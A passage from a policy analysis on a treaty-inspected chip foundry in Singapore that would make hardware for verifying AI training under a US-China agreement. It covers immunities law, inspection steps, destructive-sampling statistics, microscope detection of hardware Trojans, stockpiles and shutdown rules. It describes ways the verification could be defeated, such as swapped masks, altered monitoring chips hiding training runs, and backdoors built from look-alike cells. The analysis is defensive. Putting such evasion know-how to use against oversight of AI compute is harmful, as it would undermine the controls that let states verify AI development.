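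Government Gazette's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020* (2020) shields the property of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, from legal search, requisition and confiscation "by whomsoever held". If the treaty body owned its masks, wafers and chips, the same wording would protect them inside a foundry's building. But the order treats the bank as having consented to entry in a fire or other emergency. A chip factory uses flammable and poisonous gases, so firefighters could not wait for two signatures there either. Both sides would have to recheck everything in the area before production resumed.

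The Act can also exempt an organisation from import and export restrictions on goods that it ships directly for its official use. A treaty body might therefore not need the Singapore permits that a foundry would need. That depends on whether installing chips in other states' data centres counts as the body's official use, which the agreement should settle. American licensing rules would still apply.

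National representatives and senior officials can receive the same immunity from legal action as an ambassador, while other staff have it only for their official acts. INTERPOL's secretary general must waive most immunities that impede justice. Waiving immunity would be harder in a body that two states controlled equally, because the state whose inspector was under suspicion could object. It would be simpler for the treaty to let Singapore expel an inspector at once and require the sending state to provide a replacement within days. Fab employees should have no immunity, since Singapore must be able to prosecute an engineer who takes a bribe.

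The Act limits personal immunities to those an international agreement requires, so the negotiators would have to write each one into the treaty. It also lets the president withdraw immunities from nationals of a country that does not treat Singaporeans the same way. Washington could urge Singapore to use this power against Chinese inspectors, so Singapore should promise not to.

The legal work can take more than a year. Singapore signed an agreement with the World Meteorological Organization in August 2017, but the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (World Meteorological Organization) Order 2018* (Singapore Statutes Online) took effect only in September 2018. The parties could save time by preparing a text before they need it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Model Agreement* is such a text, prepared for hearings that the tribunal might hold in Singapore.

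Immunity restrains Singapore's officials and courts, but it does not stop another government from giving orders to the fab's owner. It also has no effect in foreign ports, such as the one where Singapore's Terrex vehicles were seized. INTERPOL used to negotiate its protections country by country, but in November 2025 its members adopted a general agreement, according to INTERPOL's *Privileges and Immunities*. An AI treaty could similarly oblige all its parties to let sealed chips through their territory.

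### Inspectors at each step

Inspectors from both sides would need to be present at five points:

| Step | What they would do | What could still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Design release | Agree on the final layout and record its digital fingerprint | A weakness that one side planted and the other did not recognise |
| Mask making | Compare each mask with the layout, then seal it | A swap after the comparison |
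| Production | Count wafers and check which machines and recipes process them | A slight change in chemical treatment |
| Packaging | Match each chip to its wafer and look for extra parts in the package | A substitute that looks the same |
| Key loading | Watch each chip generate its key, then register the public half | A faulty random number generator that makes keys easy to guess |

At design release, the two sides would do better to compare the final layout with the netlist, which chip designers already do routinely, than to repeat the translation from code to layout. Repeating the translation is a poor check because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the software may produce a different layout each time.

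The foundry's own procedures would help protect the masks. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's mask normally takes several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail, so many people in the company would know. Adding an American and a Chinese signature would be a small change. But the sign-offs would do little to reveal that somebody had swapped a mask at night, so the seals and cameras matter more after the first wafers have started.

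Arms control offers a precedent for foreign inspectors at a sensitive factory. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. The precedent is only partly useful for chips, because an inspector at the gate can recognise a missile of the wrong size but not an altered chip, which looks just like a sound one. Somebody has to watch the production line as well.

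Baker also found that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The parties could likewise start by making simple parts in Singapore, such as tamper sensors, before they trust the arrangement with signing keys.

Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so if each side had one post at the production line and one at the packaging plant, the two sides would need about 20 inspectors. Some would get bored, and a foreign agency might recruit one. Aarne and Petrie therefore want authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try regularly to corrupt the production process, with rewards for success.

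### Two signatures for every change

The treaty should require consent from both sides before anyone changes a mask, a machine's recipe or its software, or ships a chip. Neither Singapore's government nor the fab's owner could then authorise a change for one side.

One risk is that a party will refuse to approve anything. If a machine broke down and China would not approve the repair, a whole batch could be lost. The parties could approve routine maintenance in advance and set a deadline for objections to anything else. For shipments, they could release equal batches to both countries at the same time, so a party that blocked the other's chips would also hold up its own. If the parties did not agree, the production line should stop, because a delay does less harm than a chip that might not be trustworthy.

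The requirement could also be bypassed if the locks that enforce it are weak. Commercial chipmaking machines have no feature that prevents them from running until two governments sign, so their makers would have to add one. The makers' engineers also have access to the machines to service them, so one inspector from each side would have to accompany them. Both inspectors would need enough expertise to tell a repair from sabotage.

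### How many chips to destroy

A destructive sample is useful because nobody at the fab can know which chips the inspectors will choose. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered and inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, they need:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − f)

They must therefore destroy 299 chips if 1 per cent of the chips are altered, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. These numbers are about the same whether the total is half a million chips or five million. They assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognised only seven in ten, the 299 would rise to 427.

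Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one finished device in a thousand, or 5,000 chips from the five-million-chip order. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips and an 88 per cent chance of catching an altered wafer with about 2,155 working chips. Inspectors could improve their chance of catching an altered wafer by taking one chip from each of the roughly 2,320 wafers, because any chip from a fully altered wafer would reveal the change.

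No practical sample protects against a single altered chip. One altered chip among five million has only a 0.06 per cent chance of being in a random sample of 2,995. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the inspectors would have to destroy 4.75 million chips.

### When one altered chip is enough

The danger from a single altered verification chip depends on how many AI chips it covers. If every AI chip had its own signing processor, one altered processor would hide almost nothing. To hide a training run on 10,000 AI chips, a state would need about 10,000 altered processors, or 0.2 per cent of the total, and a sample of 1,497 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

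Even one altered tap could falsify the record for thousands of AI chips if it monitors a whole cluster. Stealing a powerful model may also take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note.

Random allocation would make both attacks harder. If both sides drew lots to decide where each chip went, an attacker who had altered ten chips could not send them to the data centre that mattered. The designers could also put several chips in each important position. Harack and colleagues mention a version with three devices, one from each rival and one from a trusted third party, that would alert everyone if their records disagreed. A sole treaty fab could supply three chips from separate batches, but that would not help if someone had corrupted the design they shared.

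### What the microscope work takes

Imaging chips takes far more time than making them. The best public evidence on detecting Trojans at 40 nm is a 2023 test by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team introduced ten small differences between each of four chips and its design file, and a second team looked for them. The second team milled away the back of the chip, etched off the remaining silicon and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the design.

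The microscope took about 53 hours to cover 1.05 square millimetres of the 40 nm chip, and the analysis took another five. The team found all ten changes, along with 15 false alarms. At 28 nm, it found only seven of the ten and had 360 false alarms, many of them from dust or debris. These results are a good reason to prefer 40 nm for the signing processor.

At the 40 nm rate, one microscope would take 52 days to examine a chip of 25 square millimetres. A sample of 299 chips would take 43 microscope-years, and a sample of 2,995 would take about 430. Examining the 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a secret alteration would be infeasible.

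There are several ways to reduce the imaging time. The 40 nm test chip fitted about 918,000 logic cells, the small building blocks of a circuit, into its square millimetre, so a simple signing processor could be much smaller than 25 square millimetres. If inspectors had to image only one square millimetre of each chip, 2,995 chips would take 17 microscope-years, and a laboratory with 20 microscopes could finish in about ten months. The laboratory might cost tens of millions of dollars, several times the price of the wafers. Imaging time also depends heavily on microscope settings. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from under a minute to almost 31 days for the same small 130 nm chip, with the slowest settings giving the most detail.

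These estimates cover only the lowest layer. An attacker could also change the wiring above it, so inspectors would need to strip and image the other layers on at least some of the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping different copies of a chip to different layers, which would save time but require more microscopes.

Better software has made the search more reliable. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images and found every planted change, even at 28 nm. But they also found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back, and showed that an attacker could use them to build a working backdoor. They recommend leaving those cells out of the design, which should add little overhead. The treaty's designers would therefore need to examine the foundry's cell library before they began.

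### A stockpile and a second site

A stockpile gives the parties time if production stops. The order for five million chips already includes about a million for spares and tests. If 2 per cent of the four million installed chips failed each year, a million spares would last about 12 years. Another million chips would take roughly 464 wafers, costing about US$900,000 at UMC's average price, excluding packaging and testing.

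New data centres would use up the stockpile much faster than chip failures would. A serious design flaw would make the whole stockpile useless, because every chip would share it. The parties should therefore not make 20 years' supply at once.

Storage is a harder problem than cost. Chips stored in Singapore could be cut off in a crisis, while each rival would have years to tamper with any stored on its own territory. The parties could divide the stock among the three countries under joint seals and sample it again before use. Keys should be added only when a chip is installed, so that stealing a stored chip does not expose a key. Both sides should also keep a few thousand sealed chips from each period of production, because better microscopes might later reveal a Trojan that today's miss. Anyone planning a secret alteration would have to consider that risk.

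A second fab would protect against a longer stoppage and prevent Singapore from threatening to cut off the only supply. The two fabs would have to be vulnerable to different things. GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab, for example, would be useful if something happened to the company's Singapore fab, but the same executives run both. Almost any second site would also be exposed to American export controls because it would use American machines. Chips made with a different foundry's process need a new layout and new masks, so the parties would have to prepare the site and make small batches there long before an emergency.

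With two sites, the parties could put a chip from each in the same device and compare them. This is a variant of Aarne and Petrie's scheme, in which each bloc makes its own processor. An attacker would have to corrupt both fabs in the same way. But if the device locked whenever the two chips gave different results, corrupting one fab would be enough to shut down data centres on both sides.

### Rules for closing the fab

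The treaty should let either party suspend production but require both to agree before it restarts. If one party withdrew, or inspectors confirmed tampering, the line would close. Both sides would count the wafers, destroy the masks and unfinished chips together, delete the recipes for the treaty chip, and divide the stockpile by a formula agreed in advance.

They would also stop registering new keys, so chips that left the fab afterwards would be useless as evidence. Harack and colleagues compare this protection to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues recommend that a verification system be able to revoke keys already in use, which the parties would need if they found a bad batch of chips after installation. The rules should specify who can revoke keys, because a party that could do so at will could disable its rival's verification.

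Singapore should have the right to suspend production without giving a reason. If a great power secretly made a demand, Singapore could then stop production instead of having to yield or openly accuse that power. The power that made the demand would know why production had stopped, and the other power would at least know to ask. Suspending production would take less courage than refusing the demand, although the power that made it might still punish Singapore.

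Singapore could give two years' notice of a permanent exit, slightly longer than VSMC took to build its fab. The stockpile should last at least that long. The parties would also have to deposit money at the start to compensate the foundry, or its owner might resist closing the line.

### What a foundry would let inspectors see

Most of these terms can work on a shared commercial line. The parties can inspect the design, masks, packaging and keys, destroy samples and build up a stockpile without interfering with other customers' wafers. They could also have immunity for a locked store and an office on site. They would need a separate line to use machines that accept only the agreed design, film continuously, or keep Singapore's officials out of the whole production area.

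The foundry's main concern would be its process secrets, meaning the temperatures, chemicals and timings that give it a good yield. UMC would not want a Chinese inspector to take these to a competitor such as SMIC, or an American one to pass them to Intel. Secrets at 40 nm are less valuable than those at the leading edge, since several companies have run similar processes for years. The foundry could reject inspectors who had recently worked for a competitor, and ban those it accepts from joining one for some time afterwards.

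A foundry could prove some facts without showing its recipes, which is the kind of data sharing that Ilhan and colleagues favour. Its machines could record every step and immediately give both sides a digital fingerprint of each record. If a sample chip later looked wrong, the foundry would open the records in a secure room, and inspectors could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed them. However, this check would not catch a record that was false from the start because someone had tampered with the machine's sensors, so a shared line would have to rely more on destructive sampling.

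### How far the terms would blunt the four demands

The stockpile would be the best protection if Washington halted the machines. Both countries could use it to replace failed chips for years, so Singapore would not have to respond quickly. A store of spare parts would help for a few months. The United States could also promise in the treaty to license parts, service and shipments, but Washington would decide whether to keep that promise. Immunity under Singapore law would not help if Washington halted the machines.

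Publishing the chip's design would remove most of the value of seizing the design, and an order like the one covering the Bank for International Settlements would protect the masks and files from Singapore's courts and police. Neither measure would protect the foundry's recipes, which an engineer or an inspector could still pass on.

The terms would do most to discourage a large secret alteration. In the invented example of the cost rule, Singapore should refuse if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. Sampling one chip in a thousand gives an 88 per cent chance of catching an altered wafer, even without the inspectors on the line. The chance of catching ten swapped chips is only 1 per cent, so Singapore's honesty and counter-intelligence would still matter. Random allocation and devices with several chips would protect against that attack better than a larger sample.

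In a war over Taiwan, the parties could use stockpiled chips while they started up a second site that had no Taiwanese owner. Immunity would protect the treaty body's chips from requisition but would not keep UMC's or Vanguard's machines running. No treaty term could make Singapore keep a fab open if doing so might draw it into the fighting. If Singapore closed the fab, the inspectors would have to destroy the masks and unfinished wafers before they lost access to them.
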